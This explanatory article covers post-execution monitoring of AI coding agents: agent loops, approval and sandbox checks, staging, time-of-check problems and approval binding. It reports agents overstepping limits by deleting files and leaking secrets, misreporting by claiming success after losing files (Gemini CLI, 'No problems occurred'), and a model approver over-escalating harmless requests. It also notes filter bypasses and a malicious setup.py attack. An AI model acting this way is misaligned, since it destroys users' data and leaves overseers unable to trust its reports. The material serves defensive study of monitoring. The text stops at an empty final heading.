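# Checking what an AI agent's action changed after it has run

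## How an agent changes a system and where checks can be placed

Post-execution monitoring of AI agents means examining what an agent's action changed in a computer system after it ran. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. These tools let it run commands, edit files, update databases and send requests to outside services. Many safeguards apply before an action runs, when a rule, a person or a second model allows or blocks what the agent proposes. These checks can cover the request but only part of what it will change, so an action can pass, finish without an error and still leave the system in a condition that nobody wanted. Post-execution monitoring looks for the actual changes and compares them with what someone approved, which helps people decide whether to keep or undo them.

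### A file loss in July 2025

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move its files into a new folder. According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, a blog post on recovery from agent errors, the agent's command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. It then ran commands to move the files into the missing folder, and the files disappeared. Finally, it listed the contents of the old folder, found no files and declared this stage of the work complete.

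That listing was a poor post-execution check, because the source folder would be empty whether the files had all been moved successfully or all been lost. Only checking the destination could have shown which had happened.

Gupta filed a bug report with a log of the session. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to both and dates the loss to 21 July. How the files vanished is less certain. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), Gupta's explanation was that the Windows move command renames a file when the destination folder does not exist, so each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before it until a single file remained. But Gupta warned that he had "almost zero knowledge of how the Windows CLI tool actually works" and had written the analysis with an AI's help. In his Hacker News discussion, which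 the site frontpage reproduces, one commenter objected that Windows refuses to move several files onto one file name. Another pointed out that the session's output shows no sign of the file that should have survived. The commenters were arguing from commands and printed output, and a listing of both folders before and after each command would have settled the question.

According to Gupta's analysis, the agent never checked whether the folder it had just tried to create existed, a step programmers call a read-after-write check. This finding does not depend on how the move command works.

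### The agent loop

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how coding agents misuse their access to files, describes the machinery that these agents share. The language model produces only text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, each a structured request to run a command, edit a file, query a database or use a service. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then produces another call. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the task ends or the user stops it, sometimes after hundreds of rounds. The transcript records all the messages, tool calls and tool outputs.

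A harness usually offers two kinds of tool for working with files. Built-in tools, which the harness implements itself, handle common operations such as reading, writing and searching. A shell tool runs any command the user could type, with the user's privileges unless something restricts it.

State means the files, records, settings, permissions and processes that an action can change. An effect is anything an action does to the state or to the outside world, whether or not anyone asked for it. The model's only information about the state comes from the transcript, which contains whatever the tools printed. If a command fails without a clear message, or changes something that its output leaves out, the transcript no longer matches the state, but the model still bases its later calls on the transcript. Vanlightly calls this drift. He doubts that an agent should attempt its own repairs after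 drift, because the error that caused the damage is still present and can disrupt the recovery.

### Checks before the action runs

A harness can check a tool call before running it. Zhong and colleagues compared the guardrails in six products: Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Gemini CLI, Cursor, OpenCode and the Copilot agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor.

A tool policy is a rule that determines whether a built-in tool can access a file, often based on the file's location. It can allow the access, block it or refer the decision to the user. By default, Cursor's built-in tools can access files outside the project folder, Claude Code's require the user's approval, and Gemini CLI's are blocked. The Gemini CLI default fits the last message from Gupta's agent, which reported that it could not search outside the project. Tool policies don't cover shell commands, because the harness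 does not implement those commands.

Command filters cover some of that gap. A filter matches the text of a shell command against a list of patterns and allows the command, blocks it or asks the user. The default lists range from no rules in Cursor to about 150 in Claude Code. Every rule checks the wording of the command, without any information about its effects.

A sandbox limits which files a command can reach. The harness sets these limits before the command runs, and they are enforced while it runs. Codex and Cursor turn on a sandbox by default and offer to rerun a command without it if the command fails inside. In Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot, the user has to turn it on. A sandboxed command can still damage any file it has permission to write.

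An approval prompt shows the user the proposed call and waits for an answer. Claude Code has settings for when and how often it asks for approval (Fortune, 2026). The same article describes a user, Grigorev, whose agent erased his production system. Grigorev wrote afterwards that he had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion when he let the agent make and execute the changes from end to end.

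A model-based guard is a second language model that reads the proposed call, often with part of the transcript, and returns a verdict. Unlike a fixed pattern, it can use context such as the user's original request. Its verdict is still a prediction about a command that has not yet run.

Users can turn off many of these checks. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files while running in Codex. Sottiaux wrote that, most commonly, the user had enabled full access and was running without the sandbox or a further protection called auto review. The checks can also fail while they are on, as they did in many of the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

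### Proposal, execution, commit and dependent work

An action has four moments that matter for monitoring. At the proposal, the model has produced a tool call but nothing has changed. At execution, the harness or another program runs the call and makes the changes. The commit then makes those changes permanent. Finally, dependent work starts when the next command, task or program relies on the result.

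With ordinary files, a command's changes are committed practically as soon as it runs. By Gupta's account, his files were gone as soon as the move commands finished. But those commands depended on the earlier command to create the folder. Checking the parent folder after that command and before the first move would have been enough to stop the sequence with every file still in place.

Databases can run commands without immediately committing the changes. A transaction is a group of commands whose changes stay provisional until a commit makes them permanent or a rollback discards them all. Until then, a program working inside the transaction can read what the commands wrote, while other users of the database normally see the old data.

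A check can therefore run after a command executes but before its changes are committed. *Beyond Approved Actions*, a preprint by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes EffectMatch, a program that runs the agent's database command inside an open transaction, collects the changes the command produced, and only then decides whether to commit them. YoloFS, an experimental filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, similarly keeps an agent's changes apart from the original files until the user commits them. Holding changes back in this way is generally called staging.

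Outside services often leave no time to check a change while it can still be rolled back. Once a payment request has reached a bank, the sender can't recall it by rolling back its own system. A check can still run before dependent work begins, which may be the last point at which it can prevent further problems.

### Invoice 4711

The main example from here on comes from Zhang and colleagues. A business application keeps its invoices in a database, and the person responsible for the task wants invoice 4711 changed from pending to paid. The application approves only that change, so the rest of the business data being compared should stay the same. The agent proposes a command like `UPDATE invoices SET status = 'paid' WHERE id = 4711`. A connector passes the command to the database, which runs it and reports success.

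The database also contains a trigger, a stored instruction that runs automatically when a particular table changes. This trigger inserts a row into a notifications table. The agent's command does not mention the notification, and nobody approved it.

Every component has worked as designed. The agent wrote a valid command, the connector delivered it and the database executed it correctly. Reading the invoice back would correctly show that its status is now paid, but would miss the notification. If the application accepts the success message without further checks, it releases the dependent work, which here is reconciliation (matching the company's records against one another).

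The table follows the same update through the four moments.

| Moment | State of the example | What a check can examine | What a check can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The invoice is pending and the command has not run | The command, its target and the approval | Any change at all |
| Execution, before commit | The open transaction contains the paid status and the notification | Both changes | Either change becoming permanent |
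| After commit | The database holds both changes permanently | Both changes, given a record of the earlier state | Dependent work that relies on them |
| After dependent work starts | Reconciliation has used the new status | Both changes and some of their consequences | Further spread |

A careful reviewer could well find a single trigger on a single table by reading the database's configuration before the command runs. In general, though, the reviewer would have to work out every trigger that the command sets off, every further trigger that those set off, every cascading update (a change that the database carries over from one table to linked ones) and any other code on the server. EffectMatch inspects the configuration in advance to establish which routes to a lasting change it can observe or block. It then runs the command and reads the resulting changes from audit records inside the transaction,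 which is much easier than predicting them.

In the invoice example, EffectMatch finds the extra row and rolls back both changes. The invoice stays pending and the notifications table stays empty, even though the command returned success inside the transaction.

### The steps of post-execution monitoring

Monitoring needs some preparation before the action runs, because a comparison requires something to compare with. In order, the steps and their questions are these:

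1. Record the relevant state before the action: what was there to begin with?
2. Match the action that runs against the approval: is this the action that someone approved, and does the approval still apply?
3. Record the state again after execution: what is different now?
4. Compare the executed change with the approved change: what is extra, missing or wrong?
5. Assess each difference: does it do harm?
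6. Hold back the work that relies on the result: what must not go ahead yet?
7. Roll back the change or, where that is impossible, offset it with a new action such as a refund: how much can anyone still undo?
8. Examine the system after the repair: did the recovery work, and did it cause damage of its own?
9. Test the monitor on faults that the testers have planted: how much does it miss?

In practice, some of these steps overlap. Dependent work has to wait as soon as the action runs, while the comparison is still under way. Otherwise, reconciliation may use the new status of invoice 4711 before anyone discovers the notification.

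## Why an approved action can still do harm

The database gained a notification that no one had approved, even though nobody made a mistake with invoice 4711. Even when nothing changes between approval and execution, an approved action can do harm in three ways. The check may be based on a command's wording rather than its effect. The system that receives the command may contain logic that makes further changes. Or an input to the action, such as a software update, may already be malicious when the agent downloads it.

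### A command's wording and its effect

Developers often package a project for release with a command like `make package`, which runs whatever steps the project's build file lists. In a test project that Zhong and colleagues built, those steps also deleted the source code, licence and README file through a three-level chain of build file and scripts. An approval prompt would show the user only `make package`, with no sign of the deletion.

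A user who approves `python3 setup.py` approves running all the code in that file, probably without having opened it. One report that Zhong and colleagues collected describes an attack in which Copilot's agent ran a malicious `setup.py`, which sent system files to the attacker's server.

Command filters are similarly weak because they can block one command but allow others with the same effect. Blocking `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, still leaves `unlink`, `find -delete` and Python's `os.remove`. A program's effects can also depend on its arguments. People mostly use `sed` to print an edited copy of a text, but it can also write to files, and a flaw in Claude Code let some of these writes pass as read-only commands. Chained commands add another problem, because the approval prompt may not show them all. A Codex user complained that it displayed only the first command in a chain.

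### Changes added by the target system

A database trigger can make additional changes even when a command's own effects are clear from its text. Zhang and colleagues measured how well a rule based on the visible command catches such changes. They took three database tasks from a public benchmark and wrote a rule for AgentSpec, an existing system for enforcing rules on agents' actions. The rule checked what kind of change each database command made and to which tables.

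When the command contained an unapproved write, the rule blocked it in all nine runs. The researchers then kept the commands unchanged and installed triggers that added a write, removed a requested row or altered a value. The rule allowed all 27 of these runs. In one task, the command imported 200 customer records, and a hidden trigger could also change an unrelated table called Genre. The rule did not block the command because it does not mention that table.

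The researchers planted these triggers as faults, but real triggers usually exist for good reasons. Someone presumably wanted a notification to go out when an invoice is paid, and the approver might have accepted it if anyone had mentioned it. An unapproved change is therefore not always harmful, but a check that misses the change can't be used to judge whether it is.

### Compromised inputs

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) describes an agent whose user wants a routine software update from the vendor's official server. An attacker has taken over the server and put a malicious update there, signed with a stolen certificate (the credential that lets a computer confirm who produced a file). The agent installs the update, and the machine joins a botnet, a group of hijacked computers that flood other sites with traffic.

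Before installation, a check could confirm the user's request, the server's address and the signature. All three would be in order.

The scenario is hypothetical, but similar attacks do happen. Zhong and colleagues cite cases from 2025 and 2026 in which attackers targeted coding agents through tampered packages. Their own example is `cargo build`, the standard build command for the Rust programming language. If a project depends on a tampered package, the package's build script can read the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other machines, and edit the settings the user's command line loads at startup.

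Comparing the machine before and after the malicious update might not reveal the harm either. Any update changes many files, so the approver would need a trustworthy list of the changes to expect from this one. That list would normally come from the vendor, whose server the attacker controls. Li and colleagues assume that a separate classifier has already identified the harm, and they study how an agent should recover from it.

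### What 290 public reports record

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 are GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests filed by users. The rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

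The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits with a demonstrated attack, and 83 weaknesses without a demonstrated impact. They first worked through 100 reports by hand to define categories for causes and impacts. An agent then labelled all 290, including the first 100 as a cross-check, and the researchers reviewed its output by hand.

The table gives the impact of the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row leaves out cases where the answer is unknown.

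| Question | Findings of Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or otherwise wrote to files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where was the harm? | Outside the project 42%: system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13% |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
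| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, partial permanent loss 17%, total permanent loss 23% |

Since 42% of the cases involve harm outside the project, a monitor that watches only the project folder would miss a lot. Most agents also carried on regardless, so an agent's own report is poor evidence that an action went well. In one case, the agent told the user "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

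The last row means that 40% of the cases with known recoverability involved some permanent loss. Some of these users had no backup, and others lost work they had not yet saved to version control.

In 52 of the 290 reports, a filter checked the text of a command and missed its effect. In 31, an approval prompt gave the user too little information to decide. In 130, the model chose an action that did not match what the user wanted, and in 80, the user had set the harness to approve everything. These counts overlap because one report can have several causes. The reports support the claim that checks overlook effects, but many describe simpler failures in which the command was visibly wrong or nobody looked at it.

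The percentages describe only public reports, not agents' work in general. People file reports when they notice a problem, so unnoticed changes go unreported. The 83% who noticed immediately may therefore reflect who writes bug reports more than how visible the damage usually is. Where the affected user never noticed, the case came from a security researcher. Serious losses are also more likely to reach a public forum than mistakes the user quickly reversed, which probably raises the 40% figure. Without a count of all the actions agents took, the study can't establish a rate of harm per action or show that one product is riskier than another.

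### The limit on what a request can reveal

Zhang and colleagues examined how far a more capable checker could help, using 38 pairs of simulated business tasks. In each pair, one execution was clean and the other had a hidden effect, but the information available before execution was identical.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, acted as the approver. It judged all the requests in one batch, without tools to look anything up, and each verdict counted for both twins.

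The limit follows because each clean case has a twin with the same information. A checker that admits *x* clean cases therefore also admits their *x* twins, and can block at most the other 38 − *x*. If it admits everything, it gets all 38 clean cases right but blocks no twins. Blocking everything stops all 38 twins, but gets every clean case wrong.

Random choices don't improve the average. If the checker admits pair *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, then on average it admits Σ*p*ᵢ clean cases and blocks Σ(1 − *p*ᵢ) twins, which always add up to 38.

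GPT-5.6 Sol admitted 8 clean cases and blocked 30 twins with hidden effects, refusing 6 and escalating 24 for further review. Any approver that gives one verdict per pair would also make 38 correct decisions, so the total doesn't measure the model's skill. The 8 to 30 split does reflect its caution, since it held up 30 harmless executions to stop the 30 with hidden effects.

That is a poor tradeoff when hidden effects are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 such requests have one. A checker that holds back the same share of requests, 30 in 38, would stop about 8 of those 10, along with about 780 harmless requests. Someone would then have to review them all, and would lack the same information the checker did unless they looked for more.

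Observation after execution separated all 38 pairs, so every clean case could go ahead and every twin could be stopped. The later check had a record of what each execution had changed and an approved result to compare it with. The model had neither, so the comparison reflects a difference in information rather than skill. The experiment also doesn't measure how common hidden effects are in practice, since the researchers constructed the pairs.

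### Looking further before the action runs

The limit no longer applies if the checker is given a fact that differs between the two otherwise identical-looking cases. For invoice 4711, the trigger's definition would be enough. A reviewer who had read it could refuse the command or approve both changes.

EffectMatch reads such definitions before running a command, and it refuses to run the command if it finds a route to a lasting change that it can neither observe nor block. This works for a database that someone has set up and registered in advance, but Zhang and colleagues do not claim to analyse arbitrary code. Reading a trigger's definition may not be enough, because its effect can depend on the data. If a trigger sent notifications only for invoices above a certain amount, the reviewer would have to look up the invoice too.

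Agents could look further themselves, but in tests by Zhong and colleagues they seldom did. The `make package` project was one of 11 small projects in which a routine command had a destructive side effect. The researchers kept each project 10 to 41 lines long so that an agent could inspect the code easily.

Claude Code avoided the damage in one of 11 tasks, by decompiling a program (turning the compiled file back into a readable form) and asking the user before proceeding. Copilot also avoided it once, after reading the packaging scripts and finding the deletion. Inspecting the files further worked when the agents did it, but both agents failed all three tasks in which a single readable script contained the whole behaviour.

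Gemini CLI failed nine tasks and could not run the command in the other two. Codex asked the user in all 11 tasks whether it could run the command outside its sandbox. It named the command but not the command's hidden effects, so the researchers did not count asking as preventing the harm.

These agents ran on models from early 2026, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may inspect more before they act, but they will still have little to inspect when the logic runs on another company's server. One alternative is to run the action in staging and check what it changed before the commit.

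### The case for checking first

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, argues that agents need more checks before an action takes effect, and that later checks miss an important kind of error. The paper compares an action's target effect *T*, what it should bring about, with its realised effect *R*, what it does bring about. If *R* matches *T*, the action is a success. If the action is refused or has no effect, and the agent finds out, it is a clean failure, because the agent can try again. In a silent failure, the action takes effect, but *R* differs from *T* and nothing signals the error.

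This is close to a silent change, which is a lasting change that does not appear in any error, success message or agent report. The notification is a silent change, and if the target includes leaving all other business data alone, it also makes the whole invoice update a silent failure.

Althoubi's method establishes the right answer before anything runs. For code edits, this means writing the correct final file first, then the instruction that should lead to it. For shell commands, the known answer is only whether the command is valid.

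The shell benchmark has 9,930 commands for 482 tools. One fifth are valid and come from a public collection of examples. The others contain a nonexistent program, broken syntax or an option that the tool does not have. A checker that runs no language model caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. When it gave no verdict on one ambiguous kind of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% without reducing detection. It typically took under 3 milliseconds per command.

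The part of the checker that tests syntax and program names caught every error of those two kinds without a false alarm. This perfect score was almost guaranteed, because Althoubi used the same two utilities to confirm that the test commands were invalid and to detect them afterwards. Many of these errors would also have been obvious without the checker, since a command that names a nonexistent program produces an error message.

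The code edits are much better evidence about silent failure. Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files and expressed each in several formats. In some trials, Althoubi then changed the file's indentation or shifted its lines, as can happen after an agent reads a file but before it edits it.

| How the edit finds its place | Correct edits after the file had shifted | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
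| Exact quotation of the old code | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate match to the quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Diff with surrounding lines as context | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Function name | 87.3% in an unchanged file | 12.7% in an unchanged file |

If someone inserts a line near the top of a file, an earlier instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 still runs, but it overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. An instruction that quotes the old code either finds it or fails with an error. Identifying code by function name was unreliable even in unchanged files, because some files contain two functions with the same name.

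The silent failure rate of approximate matching rose to 39.3% when one edit had to change several places, though its results in the table look good. Althoubi's remedy is a program that requires enough quoted text and refuses any ambiguous match. It produced one silent failure in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51% of single edits in altered files, compared with 98% for approximate matching.

All these errors are synthetic, so the percentages don't measure how often agents make such errors. Althoubi tried only 42 commands and 9 edits from a real model, and all were valid.

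Althoubi acknowledges that the method also can't catch a valid command with a harmful effect, because it only checks whether an action can run validly and unambiguously. `make package`, the update to invoice 4711 and the command that installs the signed malware are all valid.

### Which later checks miss silent failures

Althoubi argues that tests, reviewers and rollback can all fail to deal with harm after an action has run. A test can pass because it doesn't cover the damaged part of the file. A reviewing model may overlook a subtly wrong edit, and a person can't audit every action of a fast agent. A silent failure raises no error, so it doesn't trigger a rollback that depends on one.

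A check can miss harm if it looks at only part of the result or depends on an error signal. For example, reading invoice 4711 back confirms its new status but does not show that the change also sent a notification. In July 2025, Gemini CLI listed a source folder that was empty, but the listing did not show that the files had been lost.

Zhang and colleagues tested rollback on error by running twelve business tasks in a private copy of the data and discarding the copy whenever a tool reported an error. They introduced four kinds of fault (omitted writes, duplicate writes, wrong values and extra changes), which left an incorrect result in 117 runs. The error-based rule accepted all 117, and it rejected 12 duplicate-write runs whose final result was correct. Comparing the resulting data with the approved result caught all 117 incorrect runs.

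So a check's timing doesn't explain why it misses failures. Althoubi's experiments compare each edit's actual effect with its target after the edit has run, which is the only way to count silent failures. Comparing the whole relevant state requires no error message or guess about where the damage might be, but it does require a target that someone set independently of the agent's action. The benchmark supplies a target for every edit, but in ordinary coding work the finished file usually doesn't exist until the agent writes it.

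An approved action can also do harm when the approval identifies its target only by line number. Suppose the approved change is to replace lines 40 to 52 with new text. If the file has shifted, the agent overwrites the wrong lines, but the result still matches the approval. If the approval also quoted the code to be replaced, the comparison would reveal the error. Althoubi's advice to identify edits by content is therefore as useful for a later comparison as for an earlier check.

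The two positions also overlap. Althoubi wants checks before an action "takes effect", and Althoubi's examples include a staged database write that a program checks before commit. By then the command has already run and produced its changes, so this is also a post-execution check.

Some harm does not show up in a before-and-after comparison. When the build script in the `cargo build` example reads an SSH key, the key file does not change. If the script sends the key to an attacker, restoring every file on the machine will not undo the leak. Zhong and colleagues therefore want the system to block such reads or ask about them before they happen, although they would let agents make reversible changes first and have them reviewed afterwards.

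## When the approved action and the executed action come apart

The update to invoice 4711 and the command that packaged the project both ran exactly as approved. But something often changes between a check and the action that relies on it.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it still held. The problem is an old one in file systems, where a common fix is to combine the check and the action into one step that nothing can interrupt. Agents tend to leave more time between the check and the action, because after an agent reads something with one tool call, the model takes a second or two to produce the next, and a person may take an hour to approve it.

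### What can change after an approval

*Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin course slides, uses the example of a makeup quiz. Suppose an instructor approves releasing the quiz to one student for 50 minutes on an October afternoon.

The state can change after the instructor approves an action but before the agent runs it. If a colleague publishes the quiz in that time, the agent's request is still the one the instructor approved, but the reason for it no longer applies.

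The arguments can also change. The agent might rewrite the request after the instructor approves it and add a second student or a later closing time without the instructor seeing the new version.

The harness can also use one approval twice. If the course website publishes the quiz but its reply gets lost, the harness may repeat the request, and the student receives two announcements.

A change in state after approval is easy to overlook because the request looks the same. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that blocks a vendor after someone has approved the vendor's invoice for payment. The command hasn't changed and the invoice is still pending, but the approval no longer fits the circumstances.

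The gap between check and use can also be very short. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that operate a web browser. The agent picks a target on the page, but the page changes before the click arrives, so the click does something else. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reports that this study found the problem in ten open-source browser agents. Only two of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey deal mainly with this gap. But Rashidi finds the same cause, that "authorization is checked once and trusted forever", in other problems, such as a permission that outlasts the subtask it was meant for.

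### TOCTOU-Bench

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built TOCTOU-Bench, a benchmark for this problem. They started with the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. Each task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls. They removed tasks about prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the data an agent reads) and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, because the problem requires a check followed by an action. That left 66 tasks.

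They then labelled each task by hand, counting it as vulnerable if an earlier call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call depended on it being unchanged. They labelled 56 of the 66 tasks vulnerable. A change between the two calls could spoil these tasks, but the label doesn't indicate whether such a change ever happens.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences, using GPT-4o as the main model. One was prompt rewriting, in which a language model rewords the user's request to encourage a single step, or a fresh check immediately before the action. This reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The researchers think the effect was small because the requests were so explicit that the agent had little choice of tools.

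Despite its name, state integrity monitoring tracks the sequence of tool calls and does not compare states. GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions and lists pairs of tools that could form a check and a later action. A program then stops the agent before it completes a listed pair. The monitor found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, but only 14% of the vulnerable sequences the agent planned.

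Tool fusing joins the check and the action in one tool. In the Slack tasks, it cut the average time between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. It saves this time by skipping the model's interpretation of the check's result, so it suits only actions that don't depend on that interpretation. There would also be no time for a person to approve the action after the check.

With all three defences combined, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is surprisingly low, since hand labelling had found a vulnerability in 55 of 66 plans (83%). The combined test used the monitor for detection, and a monitor that catches 14% of 55 vulnerable plans would flag about eight, which is 12% of 66. Both figures therefore probably count only the vulnerabilities that the monitor flagged. If so, the defences reduced the flagged runs from about eight to about five, and most vulnerable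 runs were never counted.

### Stale evidence in newer agents

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, tested 17 much newer coding agents on tasks that change while the agent is working. They let an agent begin a task, saved its history and workspace, and continued from that point twice, once with no change and once with a relevant change, such as a colleague's edit to the code. The benchmark has 120 scenarios in 12 families, and each scenario introduces its change at nine points.

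GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones. When it succeeded without the change, it also succeeded with the change less than a third of the time. Some of that loss may be due to chance, because a model can make different choices from the same starting point and the researchers did not control for this.

The original tests could miss the damage. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol was working on the code of Django, a web framework, when a colleague added a programming interface to it. The agent used the new interface at first, then removed it while fixing the original problem. All 39 original tests still passed.

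Ten scenarios involve stale evidence, where the agent relies on information that describes an earlier state. The agent has to get current information before it edits the code or accepts the work as complete. All 17 agents scored zero on these scenarios.

A pair of continuations earns credit only if both pass every check that applies to them, unless the agent had already finished before the change. In the changed continuation, one check requires a recorded fresh observation, so an agent can write correct code and still score zero because it never queried the source again. A zero therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent did damage by acting on old information.

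Huang and colleagues examined two of the stale-evidence cases in detail, both with GPT-5.6 Sol. The code repository had not changed in either case. In one, the agent switched back to the current source and made the requested edit correctly, but it never read the evidence from that source and edited more than the task allowed. In both cases the agent also failed the unchanged continuation, so the paired score would have been zero however it had handled the stale source.

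The researchers also tried helping five of the agents across the whole benchmark by telling them about the change, giving them a fresh view of the state and removing the conversation from before the change. Paired success rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, but reached only 11% to 18%. Reminding the model to look again is therefore a weak safeguard, and an ordinary program can make the check every time.

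### Binding an approval to one execution

Binding means tying an approval to one exact action, under stated conditions, for a single execution. UT Austin works through the method using the quiz. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) describe a version they built as a gateway, a separate program between the agent and its tools.

The first step is to prepare the complete action without running it. For the quiz, this includes the course, the student, the opening and closing times and the exact questions. It also includes the preconditions that the student has made no attempt and nobody has published the quiz. An instruction like "sort out the makeup quiz" would be too vague to approve, because the agent would choose the details after approval.

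The program then puts the action into a standard form, because the same action can be written in several ways, for example with its fields in a different order. It computes a digest of this form, which is a short string that changes if even one character of the form changes. There is no known practical way to find two different forms with the same digest. If *C*(*a*) is the standard form of action *a* and *H* is the function that computes the digest, the digest of *a* is *d* = *H*(*C*(*a*)). The program will later run an action *a*′ only if *H*(*C*(*a*′)) = *d*.

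The approval contains this digest, the approver's identity, an expiry time and a nonce (a random value that the system accepts only once). In the slides, the approval expires after 15 minutes.

An approver can't tell from a digest what an action does, so they need a description in words, and it matters who writes it. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as approvers. When the models saw only the agent's own description, they refused 30% of the requests that departed from the user's task. When they saw a description the gateway had generated from the action itself, they refused 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The researchers did not test human approvers.

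Just before execution, the program checks that the state still meets the preconditions. If the student has already started the quiz, the program stops and prepares a new request. Deciding what has to stay the same is difficult. If the whole system must be unchanged, an approved action on a busy database might never run.

When an action applies to records selected by a database query, checking only that the records still meet the query's conditions can miss changes that matter to the approver. *VirtualSet* (2026) compares this rule with a stricter one that requires the recorded evidence behind the approval to be the same. Of 156 cases that passed the looser rule, 60 differed from the approved evidence. For example, a query for products with fewer than ten items in stock would still select a product whose stock had risen from two to nine, although the approver might no longer want to reorder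 it.

For invoice 4711, the preconditions would have to include the vendor's status, which the invoice's status field doesn't include. The check should also run as close to the write as possible. Adding `AND status = 'pending'` to the end of the update command makes the database check the invoice's status as part of the update, so the command changes nothing if someone has already marked the invoice as paid.

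The program can now execute the action once. It marks the approval as used and runs the stored action, even if the agent has since sent a new version. It has to check and mark the approval in a single indivisible step, or two copies of the harness could both find the approval unused. Wu, Zhang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, tested such a mechanism with a simulated financial transfer. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same approval ran at once, and exactly one succeeded. The mechanism kept its records in memory, so the trials are weak evidence about what happens after a crash.

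EffectMatch marks the approval as used before the action can have any effect, and the approval stays used after a crash. Someone may have to reapprove an action that never ran, but a restart cannot reuse the old approval to run the action twice.

Finally, the program saves a receipt with the action, the approval, the preconditions it rechecked and the effects it observed. For the quiz, the receipt would include the identifier that the course website assigned. UT Austin advises checking the receipt against the outside system.

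### How agent runtimes handle approvals

Kodathala and colleagues also examined ten agent runtimes, the libraries and tools developers use to build or run agents. They define seven properties an approval should have.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Independence | The agent cannot produce, alter or reuse the approval |
| Binding | Only the approved action can run |
| Single use | The approval expires and permits at most one execution |
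| Trusted display | Trusted code describes the action to the approver |
| Verifiable record | An outsider can confirm that the user's device signed the approval |
| Limited grants | A standing permission covers only actions within the limits the user accepted |
| Limited volume | An agent cannot obtain approval by sending many requests |

The comparison covers all of these except limited grants. For nine runtimes, the researchers wrote small test programs and replaced the language model with a stand-in, so the results did not depend on a model's choices. For the tenth, OpenClaw, they only read the code. They could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms.

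| Runtime or mechanism | Keeps to the approved arguments? | After a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Executes again on the old approval |
| AutoGen's approval for code | Yes | Asks again |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) Python SDK | Yes | Not applicable |
| Google ADK | Partly | Executes again on the old approval |
| LangGraph | No | Executes again on the old approval |
| Agno | No | Executes again on the old approval |
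| Pydantic AI | No | Executes again on the old approval |
| CrewAI's check before a tool call | No, though the researchers rate the gap as minor | Asks again |

The OpenAI library ties each approval to one call and one exact set of arguments, and rejects a resumed run if either differs. AutoGen runs exactly the code that the user approved. The MCP library, which connects agents to tools, keeps the arguments on the server. Google ADK rejected all five mismatched confirmations in the test, but its protection still depends on nobody altering the stored session. In the four libraries that failed, other code can change the arguments between approval and execution. Storing the approved action with its digest and executing that stored copy fixes this.

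Running an action with the approved arguments is of limited use if the approver never saw them. In a separate test of the MCP library's approval form, payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts produced identical approval requests.

The repeated executions happen because five of the runtimes keep their record of used approvals with the rest of the run's saved state. Suppose a developer saves the run after the instructor approves the quiz announcement but before the agent sends it. The agent then sends it, and the runtime marks the approval as used. If the developer restores the saved run, the mark disappears, the approval looks unused and the agent sends the announcement again.

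Giving each approval its own nonce prevents this if the list of used nonces is stored where the rollback does not affect it. An expiry time only limits how long a repeat is possible.

These runtimes are still changing. In Agno 3.0.9 and 3.0.10, one approval could let a call run twice even without a rollback. Version 3.1.3 fixed that, but still repeated the call after a rollback.

The researchers could measure volume limits for seven mechanisms, and none of the seven capped the number of pending requests. They also concluded from reading the interfaces that no runtime produces an approval record that an outsider could verify.

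These results cover the approval features that the runtimes provide by default. A development team can add its own nonces and stored actions, and some probably do. The researchers did not test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, so the table does not show how those products handle approvals.

### The right action with an unapproved effect

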